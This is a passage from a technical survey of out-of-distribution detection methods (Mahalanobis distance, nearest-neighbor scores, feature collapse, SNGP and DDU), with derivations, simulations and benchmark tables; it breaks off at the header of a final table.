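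Simulations by Morteza and Li show the same effect with several classes. They placed the class means at distance 10 from the OOD mean, set every variance to 1 and gave the detector the true parameters, so there was no estimation error. FPR95 rose as the number of features went from 100 to 1,000, and it was higher with 100 classes than with 10.

### Why the classes share one covariance matrix

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so with d features it has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or 2,098,176 for 2,048 features. Separate matrices for CIFAR-10's ten classes would have 21 million free entries in total, and each matrix would be estimated from 5,000 training images. A tied covariance, which is one matrix shared by all classes, has 2.1 million and is estimated from all 50,000.

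When a class has fewer training images than the network has features, its estimated covariance matrix is not only imprecise but has no inverse. Once their mean is subtracted, n feature vectors span at most n − 1 directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and DenseNet-169 has 1,664 features, so the covariance matrix for one class has zero variance in at least 1,165 directions, where the distance formula would divide by zero. A pseudo-inverse avoids this by skipping those directions, but the distance then ignores any deviation along them.

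Pooling the classes solves this for CIFAR-100 because there are far more images (50,000) than features (1,664). Even a tied covariance has no inverse if some feature is constant within every class or is an exact linear combination of others. If the covariance is close to having no inverse, small rounding errors can change the computed inverse greatly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* gives this numerical instability as one reason to avoid the Mahalanobis score.

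Tying also causes errors when the classes differ in shape, because the tied covariance is an average of the class covariances. Suppose two equally common classes have variances 1 and 9 along some direction, so the tied variance is 5. A point three units from its class mean along that direction contributes 9/5 = 1.8 to the squared distance in either class. With separate covariances, it would contribute 9 for the narrow class and 1 for the wide one. The tied detector is therefore too lenient around the narrow class and too strict around the wide one.

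### What estimation error does to near-OOD detection

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated the effect of too little data. They drew n training points and n test points from the same Gaussian, with up to 2,000 features of variance 1, and fitted a mean and covariance to the training points. The test points lay further from the fitted Gaussian than the training points did, and the difference grew with the number of features.

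This follows from dividing by estimated variances. When the true variance is 1 in every direction, n = 5,000 and d = 2,000, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance matrix range from about 0.14 to 2.7. The fit underestimates the variance in some directions by chance. New points vary more in those directions than the training points did, so dividing by the small estimates inflates their distances. For Gaussian data, the average squared distance of a new point is (n + 1)d / (n − d − 2), which is about 3,340 here, compared with exactly 2,000 for the training points. With n = 50,000, it falls to about 2,080.

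A threshold set on the training images may make the detector reject most new ID images, so the threshold should be chosen using ID images that were not used in the fit.

Maciejewski and colleagues then added OOD points whose mean was shifted by 8. They concluded that Mahalanobis distance could not separate these near-OOD points from fresh ID points at n = 5,000, and that n = 50,000 improved the separation. With a shift of 32, the estimation error no longer mattered. For the shift of 8, they measured separation with Welch's t statistic, which rose from 39 at n = 5,000 to 154 at n = 50,000. But this statistic also grows with the square root of the number of test points, and they used ten times as many at n = 50,000. After correcting for this, the gap between the two groups widened only from about 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations, which corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 71% to 75%. A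 perfect fit would give about 76%, so most of the difficulty in this setup comes from the number of features and only a small part from estimation error.

Estimation error dominates once n gets close to d. In another simulation, with two classes, a tied covariance and 2,000 features, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50% with 1,000 training points per class, while a method that compares local densities of neighboring points stayed above 80%. The gap was smaller with 10,000 points per class. Estimation was easier in Lee and colleagues' main experiments. Their ResNet had 512 features and at least 50,000 training images, so estimation error inflated the average squared distance by about 1% or less. They also reported that their full detector still performed well when they trained the network on fewer images.

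A full covariance matrix can also detect OOD points by their unusual combinations of features, as in the two-feature example above, but these simulations mostly leave out this benefit. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave 1,000 of the ID features a correlation of 0.5 and left the OOD features uncorrelated, the t statistic for a shift of 8 rose from 95 to 1,278 at the same sample size.

On real networks the picture was mixed. They compared four distances on a ResNet-101 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 for CIFAR-100. The AUROC was:

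| ID data | OOD data | Euclidean | Per-class variances only | Tied covariance | Per-class covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 98.8% | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

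The tied covariance did worst on both near-OOD pairs, even though its gap between training and test distances, which indicates estimation error, was several times smaller than that of the per-class covariance. So estimation error can't be the main reason for its poor near-OOD results here. These results come from only two networks, and Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that none of the distances is best in general.

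A few unusual training images can distort the fit even when the training set is large. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes how their outlying feature vectors stretch the covariance towards a region of feature space. OOD inputs in that region then get smaller distances.

### Whether the features are Gaussian, and whether it matters

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) challenges the Gaussian assumption. It reports results from the Henze-Zirkler test, which measures how far a set of vectors departs from a multivariate Gaussian. The feature vectors of every class failed the test at the 0.05 level. This is unsurprising for a ResNet, because its penultimate features are averages of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, whereas a Gaussian always puts some probability on negative values. With thousands of images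 per class, the test can also reject because of small departures, and a rejection doesn't show how much detection suffers.

The usual reply is that a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly. Many other distributions have the same elliptical contours as a Gaussian but heavier tails. For a single class with such a distribution, ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance still ranks them by density. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) fits one Gaussian to all training features, ignoring the classes. This is a much cruder description of clustered data, but it detected OOD inputs almost as well as the class-wise fit. The score's success therefore can't depend on each class being Gaussian.

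The assumptions still matter. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared models on which the score works well with models on which it works badly. On NINCO, FPR95 was 31.3% for one Vision Transformer (ViT) and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier. The ViT's features were close to Gaussian, while those of SwinV2-B had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Other models with poor detection had similarly heavy tails. The paper also measured how much each class's variance deviates from the tied variance, as the average squared relative deviation over all directions. This was 0.05 for the ViT and 0.26 for SwinV2-B, which correspond to typical deviations of roughly 22% and 51%.

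Failing a normality test is weak evidence against the detector, but large departures from normality seem to go with poor results. Müller and Hein trace much of the problem to variation in the length of the feature vectors, which they remove by normalizing. The basic model remains in use. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, starts from Gaussian classes with a tied covariance.

### What can be proved if the model is right

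Morteza and Li derived the best possible score under the Gaussian model, assuming that the ID data are a mixture of k equally common Gaussians with a tied covariance. The ideal detector thresholds the density, which is proportional to Σ_j exp(−½ MD_j(z)). Their GEM score (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement) is the logarithm of this sum, and they prove that thresholding it gives the same decisions as the ideal detector. If the classes are not equally common, one weights each term by its class's share of the data.

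The Mahalanobis score keeps only the largest term of the sum, so it is not exactly aligned with the density. A point midway between two class means has twice the density that its nearest class alone would suggest. In practice the difference is tiny, because

max_j (−½ MD_j) ≤ GEM ≤ max_j (−½ MD_j) + log k

For 100 classes, log k is 4.6. With 2,048 features, the standard deviation of ½ MD is 32, so the correction is small compared with the ordinary variation among ID inputs. Morteza and Li's results are consistent with this. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on six OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 57.01% with the Mahalanobis score and 57.03% with GEM.

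They also prove bounds on how well GEM separates ID from OOD inputs, which need a further assumption. The OOD inputs must follow a single Gaussian with mean μ_out and the same covariance as the ID classes. Let α_j be half the Mahalanobis distance between μ_out and the mean of class j. The bounds concern the average of the sum Σ_j exp(−½ MD_j). For OOD inputs, this average is at most

Σ_j [ P(an OOD input is at least α_j from μ_out) + exp(−½ α_j²) ]

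To see why, consider an OOD input within α_j of the OOD mean μ_out. By the triangle inequality, it is at least α_j from the mean of class j, so its term for that class is at most exp(−½ α_j²). For all other OOD inputs, the term is at most 1. As μ_out moves away from every class, the bound goes to zero. The gap between the ID and OOD averages is also at most Σ_j α_j, so it goes to zero as μ_out approaches all the class means.

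These results confirm the intuition that distant OOD data are easier to detect, but they are weak guarantees. They bound average scores, not error rates such as FPR95, and the first bound is very loose in high dimensions. With 2,048 features, nearly all OOD inputs are about 45 from their own mean, so the bound is uninformative until μ_out is more than about 90 from the class means. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, a shift of 32 was already easy to detect.

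The assumption of equal covariance also matters. Suppose the OOD features have 10% less variance than the ID features in every direction, and their mean is a Mahalanobis distance of 8 from the nearest class mean. With 2,048 features, their squared distances average 0.9 × 2,048 + 64, or about 1,907. The ID average is 2,048, so the detector would rate these OOD inputs as more familiar than typical ID inputs.

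## Distance to the k-th nearest training example

The Gaussian detector describes each class by its mean and a covariance shared by all classes, so any error in that description affects the score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues instead store the feature vectors of the training images and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one, where k is a fixed number such as 50.

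The main argument for the method is that it assumes nothing about the shape of the feature distribution. Suppose a "car" class forms two separate groups, one for front views and one for side views. A Gaussian fitted to this class has its center in the gap between the groups, so an unfamiliar input in the gap can look highly familiar. But its distance to the k-th nearest training vector is large, because no training vector is close to it.

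Unlike the Mahalanobis score, the method also needs no matrix inverse or class labels. Its threshold depends only on ID data, as with the basic Mahalanobis score. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) note in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that a person can listen to the k closest training recordings and judge why the detector raised an alarm.

### The algorithm

Preparing the detector takes one pass through the training images. For each image x, the detector divides the penultimate feature vector φ(x) by its length and stores the result, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, in a feature bank. Sun and colleagues found this L2 normalization essential.

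For a new input, the detector

1. computes the normalized feature vector z*,
2. computes the Euclidean distance from z* to every vector in the bank,
3. sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest, r_k(z*),
4. accepts the input as ID if −r_k(z*) is at least the threshold λ.

The threshold λ is usually set to accept 95% of ID inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a way to set it using only the bank. The method computes the distance from each of the n stored vectors to its k-th nearest neighbor and sorts these distances in ascending order. To allow a share α of false alarms, it sets λ to the distance at position n(1 − α), which is the 47,500th for 50,000 vectors and α = 5%. As with the Mahalanobis score, new ID images may lie further out than the training images, so held-out ID images give a more reliable threshold.

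### A toy example on the unit circle

Normalization puts every feature vector on a sphere of radius 1, which is a circle when there are only two features. For two vectors a and b at an angle θ, the squared distance is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b = 2 − 2 cos θ

The squared Euclidean distance between two unit-length feature vectors grows with the angle between them, from 0 for the same direction to 2 at 90° and 4 for opposite directions. Sorting neighbors by Euclidean distance therefore gives the same order as sorting by angle or by cosine similarity.

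Suppose the bank has nine vectors. Four belong to one class, at 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°, and four to another, at 90°, 100°, 110° and 120°. The ninth, at 200°, comes from a strange or mislabelled training image. The distances for three new inputs are:

| New input | Angle to nearest | Angle to second nearest | Distance, k = 1 | Distance, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 5° | 5° | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 30° | 30° | 0.52 | 0.52 |
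| 205° | 5° | 85° | 0.09 | 1.35 |

With k = 1, the input at 205° looks as familiar as the one at 15° because a single odd training image lies near it. With k = 2, the input at 205° has by far the largest distance.

### From distance to density

The theorem that Sun and colleagues prove connects r_k to the ID density p_in, the quantity that softmax discards. It starts from an old density estimate, which *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) states for ordinary space. If a ball around a point just reaches its k-th neighbor, it contains a share k/n of the data, so the density is about k/n divided by the ball's volume. On the unit sphere in m dimensions, the surface has m − 1 dimensions, so a small patch of radius r has an area proportional to r^(m−1). This gives

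p̂_in(z) = k / (c_b · n · r_k(z)^(m−1))

with a constant c_b. On the toy circle, the patch is an arc. Around 15°, an arc of 10°, or 0.175 radians, reaches two of the nine vectors, so the density is (2/9)/0.175 = 1.27 per radian. Around 60° it is 0.21, and around 205° it is 0.07.

The second step is Bayes' rule. Let ε be the share of OOD inputs at test time and p_out their density. The probability that an input is ID is

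P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / ((1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z))

Nobody knows p_out in advance, so Sun and colleagues assume that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID data are rare. There p_out is a constant c_0, and elsewhere it is zero. The ideal detector accepts an input if P(ID | z) is at least some value β. In the low-density region, this condition becomes

p_in(z) ≥ β ε c_0 / ((1 − β)(1 − ε))

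The right-hand side is a constant. Replacing p_in with its estimate turns the condition into an upper limit on r_k:

r_k(z) ≤ [ (1 − β)(1 − ε) k / (β ε c_b n c_0) ]^(1/(m−1))

The threshold λ is minus this limit, so thresholding the neighbor distance gives the same decisions as the estimated Bayes rule. This is less surprising than it may seem, because in the theorem the OOD region is also defined to end exactly where the estimated ID density crosses the threshold.

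The estimated density values are very inaccurate. With 2,048 features, increasing r_k by 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 700 million. The lemma behind the theorem bounds the estimation error by two terms, one of which is (k/n)^(1/(m−1)). For k = 1,000 and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, this term is 0.997, and reducing it to 0.5 would take 2^2047 × k images. The theorem therefore justifies the detector's ranking of inputs only in a limit that no dataset approaches. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 2,048 directions, which would make the estimate better than the bound suggests.

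### When OOD inputs are not spread evenly

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score catches more OOD inputs than the likelihood ratio p_in/p_out at the same rate of false alarms, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. If p_out is constant, the ratio ranks inputs exactly as p_in does. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this to show that thresholding the ID density gives the best possible AUROC when OOD data are uniform.

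A neighbor detector can rank inputs in the wrong order when OOD inputs are not spread evenly over feature space. Suppose the ID density is 0.2 at point A and 0.1 at point B, so the detector scores A as more familiar. If the OOD density is 2 at A and 0.01 at B, the ratios of ID to OOD density are 0.1 and 10, and the best detector would reject A before B. This can happen with near-OOD inputs. For example, an animal classifier trained on dogs but not wolves might receive many images of wolves, whose feature vectors cluster near those of dogs, where the ID density is still fairly high.

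Whether data are "evenly spread" also depends on the space they are in, because a network can map images that are evenly spread in one space to a few tight clusters in another.

The test results of Sun and colleagues differ greatly from what we would expect if OOD inputs were spread evenly through feature space. With an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the neighbor score had an FPR95 of 10.9% on Textures and 78.2% on Places. Mislabelled ID images inflate the Places figure, but the size of the gap also suggests that the two sets occupy different parts of feature space. *OODD* (2025) addresses this unevenness by building a dictionary of likely OOD features while the system is running and using it to correct the neighbor scores. The correction therefore depends on which inputs arrive.

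### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10.

The density estimate depends on k and the number of training vectors n only through k/n. A ball that holds 1,000 of 1.28 million vectors holds about 10 vectors of a 1% sample, so the distance to the 1,000th nearest vector in the full set is nearly the same as the distance to the 10th nearest in the sample. The count in the sample varies by about three either way, which changes the density estimate by about 32%. But distance depends only weakly on density in many dimensions. Even if the features effectively varied in just 20 directions, this error would change the distance by only 1.4%.

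A k of 1,000 is large for ImageNet, which has about 1,280 training images per class. An input's 1,000th neighbor is then either near the far side of its class or in another class, so the score is closer to the distance to a whole class than to a measure of local density.

A very small k makes the detector vulnerable to stray images, as in the toy example. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), which uses neighbor distances to recognize AI-generated images, found stable accuracy for k between 10 and 50 but poor accuracy at k = 1, which it attributed to outliers in the bank. Some detectors still use k = 1. For example, one of the 17 detectors in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict material properties, uses the cosine similarity to the single nearest training vector.

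Averaging the distances to all k nearest neighbors instead of using only the k-th made little difference in the ImageNet tests when each version used its own best k. Sun and colleagues preferred the k-th distance because their theorem covers it.

### Other detectors that assume no shape

Several older outlier detectors also make no Gaussian assumption. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate a point. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the data. LODA combines many one-dimensional histograms. Principal component analysis (PCA) flags points with unusually large values in directions where the training data vary little. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors.

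Sun and colleagues ran these on the features of a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, and Bukhsh and Saeed ran them on a network that recognizes human sounds such as coughs. The averages over the OOD datasets were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | Sounds: FPR95 | Sounds: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbor | 11.1% | 97.9% | 43.9% | 92.4% |
| PCA | 37.3% | 83.1% | 93.9% | 51.9% |
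| LOF | 40.1% | 93.5% | 70.7% | 85.2% |
| One-class SVM | 52.3% | 65.2% | 61.2% | 76.7% |
| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 77.0% | 97.2% | 52.1% |
| LODA | 76.4% | 62.6% | 97.8% | 32.7% |

The neighbor score performed much better than its rivals in both cases. But both papers list a single setting for each rival, while Sun and colleagues selected k from ten values, so better settings for the rivals might narrow the gap.

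### Storage and search

The method's main burden is storing the bank of training features. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each, so at four bytes per number the full bank takes about 10.5 GB. A random 1% takes about 105 MB. In Sun and colleagues' test on contrastively trained features, FPR95 was 38.47% with the full bank and 39.18% with 1% of it, and AUROC was 90.91% and 90.55%. With ordinary training, the 1% bank had a slightly lower FPR95 than the full bank, 54.32% against 54.68%.

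An exhaustive search of the full bank takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per input. Processing an image, including the network's own computation, took 10.5 milliseconds with the full bank and 7.04 with 1% of it, the same as MSP. *CORE* (2026) timed the scores alone. The neighbor score took 0.34 milliseconds per image and used 105 MB, the size of a 1% bank. The Mahalanobis score took about 0.01 milliseconds and used 32 MB, and the energy score took less than 0.001 milliseconds and used no storage.

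Several methods reduce the memory or computation the bank requires. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) stores two bytes per number, which halves the memory, and also tests a version that searches only the predicted class. It found that neighbor search adds significant overhead mainly to small, fast networks. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the bank. They map the features through a non-linear function, find the main directions of the mapped training data, and score an input by how much of its mapped features those directions fail to capture. Doing this directly would require a table of similarities between all pairs of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, so they approximate the function with a mapping that takes much less computation.

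Detectors can also select which vectors to store instead of sampling them at random. Greedy coreset selection, described in *Federated Coreset Subsampling for Distributed Memory Banks* (2026), repeatedly adds the vector furthest from those already selected. *PaAno+* (2026), a time-series anomaly detector, clusters the vectors and keeps the one nearest each cluster's center. It lost almost no accuracy with 10% of the vectors and remained stable at 1%.

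The method used to choose the stored vectors affects what r_k measures. A random sample is dense wherever the full bank is dense, so r_k still reflects density. Greedy selection spreads the stored vectors out evenly, so r_k instead measures how far an input is from any training data. Greedy selection also tends to keep stray images because they are far from everything else.

### Classes of unequal size and density

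A single threshold on r_k can work poorly when classes differ, for example in how many training images they have. If a rare class has ten training images and k is 50, the 50th neighbor of a new image from that class must belong to another class, so the image can look unfamiliar even if it closely resembles all ten. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) tested the neighbor score on a CIFAR-100 network trained with a 50-fold imbalance between classes. The average FPR95 was 58.1%, ranging from 34.4% on Textures to 90.3% on Places. *MARVEL* (2026) used the same degree of imbalance, included retinal photographs, and found that the neighbor and Mahalanobis scores were the worst overall. It attributes this to rare classes whose feature vectors are too sparse to form compact clusters, and it uses MSP instead.

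Searching within each class is one possible remedy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) starts with the ordinary k-th distance, adds the distance to the k-th neighbor in the closest class, and subtracts the average distance to the k-th neighbor in each of the other classes. It computes these distances on logits instead of penultimate features. The score still needs at least k examples of every class.

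Classes can also differ in how tightly their vectors cluster. If the typical neighbor distance is 0.1 in one class and 0.5 in another, a threshold loose enough for the second class accepts an input at distance 0.4 from the first, four times the usual distance there. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) adjusts the distances for local density before it picks the closest neighbor. Under the assumptions of Sun and colleagues' theorem, this adjustment would be a mistake, because the plain density already gives the right ranking. The adjustment can help if OOD inputs gather around the tight classes. LOF makes a similar correction after choosing the neighbors, and did much worse than the plain distance in both comparisons above.

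Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, limit the effect of stray training images without removing them. For each feature, they compute how far the stored values lie from the average and pull the most extreme values back to a fixed percentile. They report that this lowered the neighbor score's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65% for a ResNet-50. They count iNaturalist as near-OOD, but the current version of OpenOOD counts it as far-OOD.

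### Stronger networks

The method uses only distances between feature vectors, so it depends heavily on the network that produces them. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, applied it to individual pixels in driving scenes, storing 100,000 vectors and averaging the distances to the three nearest neighbors. On photographs of roads with unexpected objects, average precision, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, was 27.8% with a ResNet-50 and 79.5% with a small Vision Transformer.

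More recent work uses networks trained on much larger and more varied data. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applied the neighbor score to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, with ImageNet as ID data. Without further training, DINOv2 beat every other general-purpose vision model in the comparison by a large margin.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tested ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the neighbor score ordered pairs of inputs better than the energy score (AUROC 92.7% against 90.4%) but did worse at the customary threshold (FPR95 32.7% against 28.6%), even though the paper chose the neighbor score's k on the test sets, which a deployed detector cannot do.

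## When feature distances rise for unfamiliar inputs and when they do not

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors measure distance after the network has transformed the input, so they flag an unfamiliar input only if its feature vector lies far from the training features. Distance scores therefore may not avoid the failure of softmax, even though they are larger for points further from the training features. For magnified inputs, one can work out exactly when the feature vector will lie far away, but for ordinary unfamiliar images, this depends on which information the network learned to discard.

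### Magnified inputs again

Scale an input x to a ReLU network by a growing factor a. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues that softmax confidence tends to 1, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the network computes a single affine map. From then on, the penultimate feature vector is

z(ax) = a·g + h

where the vectors g and h depend on x but not on a. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class c becomes

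MD_c = a² gᵀC⁻¹g + 2a gᵀC⁻¹(h − μ_c) + (h − μ_c)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ_c)

If the covariance matrix C is invertible and g ≠ 0, then gᵀC⁻¹g is positive. As a increases, the first term outgrows the other two for every class, so the Mahalanobis score grows with the square of a. The raw distance to the k-th neighbor grows in proportion to a.

If magnifying an input drives softmax confidence to 1, g cannot be 0. The growing part of the logit for class c is a(w_c · g), so all logits would stay constant if g were 0. The raw Mahalanobis score therefore grows without limit wherever the confidence tends to 1. This argument requires a true inverse of the covariance matrix, because g might lie entirely in directions that a pseudo-inverse maps to zero.

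L2 normalization removes the guarantee. The normalized vector tends to g/‖g‖, and two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart. If the features can't be negative, the maximum distance is √2, because the angle between two such vectors is at most 90°. A Mahalanobis score on normalized features is also bounded, by 4 divided by the smallest variance in any direction.

For example, take one class with mean (4, 2), variance 1 in both directions, and an input whose feature vector is (2a, a). The raw squared distance is 5(a − 2)², which is 5 at a = 1, zero at a = 2, 320 at a = 10 and 48,020 at a = 100. So the raw distance can fall before it rises, and the guarantee that it rises applies only in the limit. After normalization, the input points in the same direction as the class mean, so their distance is zero at every scale. For an input with the feature vector (0, a), the normalized distance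 is 1.05 at every scale. A normalized score therefore depends on the direction in which the features grow and not on how far they have grown, so there is no general guarantee that distances rise far from the data.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) supports the unnormalized half of this derivation. It proves that the feature vector's length goes to infinity, under a condition that excludes g = 0, and notes that Gaussian scores prevent arbitrarily high confidence far away. Its own method instead adds an "unfamiliar" class with the logit Σ w_i z_i² + b, with every w_i positive. Apart from b, this logit is a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin with variance 1/w_i for feature i, so it eventually exceeds the ordinary logits, which grow only linearly. For comparison, *An Infinite-Feature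 Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) shows that averaging over plausible weights only brings a two-class network's confidence to a constant below 1, which need not be 50%.

The derivation fails for networks with layer normalization, which rescales each input's activations to a fixed mean and variance. Rashid and colleagues point out that everything after such a layer stays bounded, so softmax confidence can't tend to 1. The features, and therefore the raw Mahalanobis score, stay bounded for the same reason. Vision Transformers apply layer normalization just before the classifier, so the argument about inputs very far from the training data gives neither score an advantage in these networks. Rashid and colleagues also found that Gaussian scores were not competitive on realistic OOD images, although the strongest methods of the time typically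 trained on additional OOD data.

### Feature collapse

The feature vector of an unfamiliar photograph may land anywhere in feature space. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) name it as a reason feature distances can miss unfamiliar inputs, since the network may map out-of-distribution inputs into regions occupied by in-distribution features.

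Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the two classes differ only in the first. A network can then classify perfectly with zero weight on the second coordinate, so (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same feature vector. Scaling up the input (0, 1) never changes the features, so g = 0 in that case. The training loss does not penalize the network for ignoring the second coordinate.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) and tested it on dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the feature vectors of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Switching to MSP or energy scores can't recover the lost information, because the network computes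 its logits from the same feature vectors. Someone who can compute a distance score can also defeat it by searching for changes to an input that move its features towards the training data.

Feature collapse can affect any two inputs, unlike neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class's training images tend to shrink onto the class mean late in training.

### Keeping input distances roughly intact

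One remedy is to constrain the network during training so that inputs that are far apart stay apart. The bi-Lipschitz condition requires that, for every pair of inputs x and x',

L₁ · d(x, x') ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x')

Here f(x) is the feature vector, d is a distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

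*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) obtains both bounds from residual connections. A residual block adds its input to its output, so it computes x + r(x), where r is the trained part. Suppose that for any two inputs at distance D, the values of r are at most αD apart, with α below 1. The block's outputs are then between (1 − α)D and (1 + α)D apart. After n such blocks, the lower bound L₁ is (1 − α)ⁿ and the upper bound L₂ is (1 + α)ⁿ.

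Spectral normalization keeps α small by limiting the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit, scales the matrix to bring the norm down to the limit.

The guarantee is loose in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and twelve blocks, L₁ is about 0.0002 and L₂ about 130, so two pairs of inputs that are equally far apart could differ more than 500,000-fold in feature distance. The proof also needs a spectral norm limit below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit to 3 in their experiments on digits. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) adds that batch normalization, which SNGP leaves unconstrained, can itself stretch distances. Any continuous function from a 3,072-dimensional pixel space to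 a few hundred features must give some different inputs the same features. The condition can therefore hold at most on the much smaller set of realistic images, which is where Liu and colleagues apply it. For these reasons, the case for the constraint depends mainly on experiments.

### SNGP and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Liu and colleagues' Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) combines spectral normalization with a new output layer. A Gaussian process compares two feature vectors by their similarity, exp(−distance²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. Its output becomes more uncertain as the similarities to all training points fall to zero. An exact Gaussian process takes too much computation for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed random layer of 1,024 cosine units and a trainable linear layer. In the last pass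 through the training data, SNGP also computes how uncertain the linear layer's weights are. This gives each logit a variance, and a large variance flattens the predicted probabilities.

The experiments tested spectral normalization and the Gaussian process separately and together, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is essentially the same as average precision. For a Wide-ResNet, a broad residual network, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with SVHN as the OOD data, AUPR was 88.2% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with spectral normalization alone, 87.6% with the Gaussian process alone and 92.3% with both (SNGP). With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the first three had between 74.5% and 74.6%, and SNGP had 80.1%. Neither part helped on its own when the network was trained on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ten networks had 88.8% on SVHN and 78.0% on CIFAR-10, and took about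 six times as long per image as SNGP.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the Gaussian process alone scored 97.6% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100, and adding spectral normalization raised these scores to 99.0% and 90.5%. Liu and colleagues also tested a language model that sorts chatbot requests into 150 intents. The AUROC for detecting requests outside these intents rose from 89.7% to 96.9%, and the Gaussian process accounted for more than half of the gain.

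Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layer is needed. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. It then fits one Gaussian per class to the features, each with its own covariance matrix, and uses the total density as the OOD score. It uses softmax entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, only to identify ambiguous ID inputs. To preserve more of the input, DDU also averages all four pixels of each 2 by 2 patch in the shortcuts where a standard ResNet keeps only one.

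For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DDU had an AUROC of 97.9% on SVHN and 91.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.0% and 91.1% for SNGP. The results are averages over 25 runs. With a single network, DDU roughly matched an ensemble of five, which scored 97.7% and 92.1%. An earlier method, which instead penalized how fast the features change, did worse than softmax entropy on CIFAR-100 (85.9% against 89.4%), so constraining distances does not guarantee better detection.

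### How much the constraint contributes

Mukhoti and colleagues also ran their density score on networks trained without spectral normalization. They included VGG-16, a network with no residual connections, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. The AUROC was:

| Network | ID data | OOD data | Softmax entropy, no constraint | Density, no constraint | Density, spectral normalization |
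|---|---|---|---|---|---|
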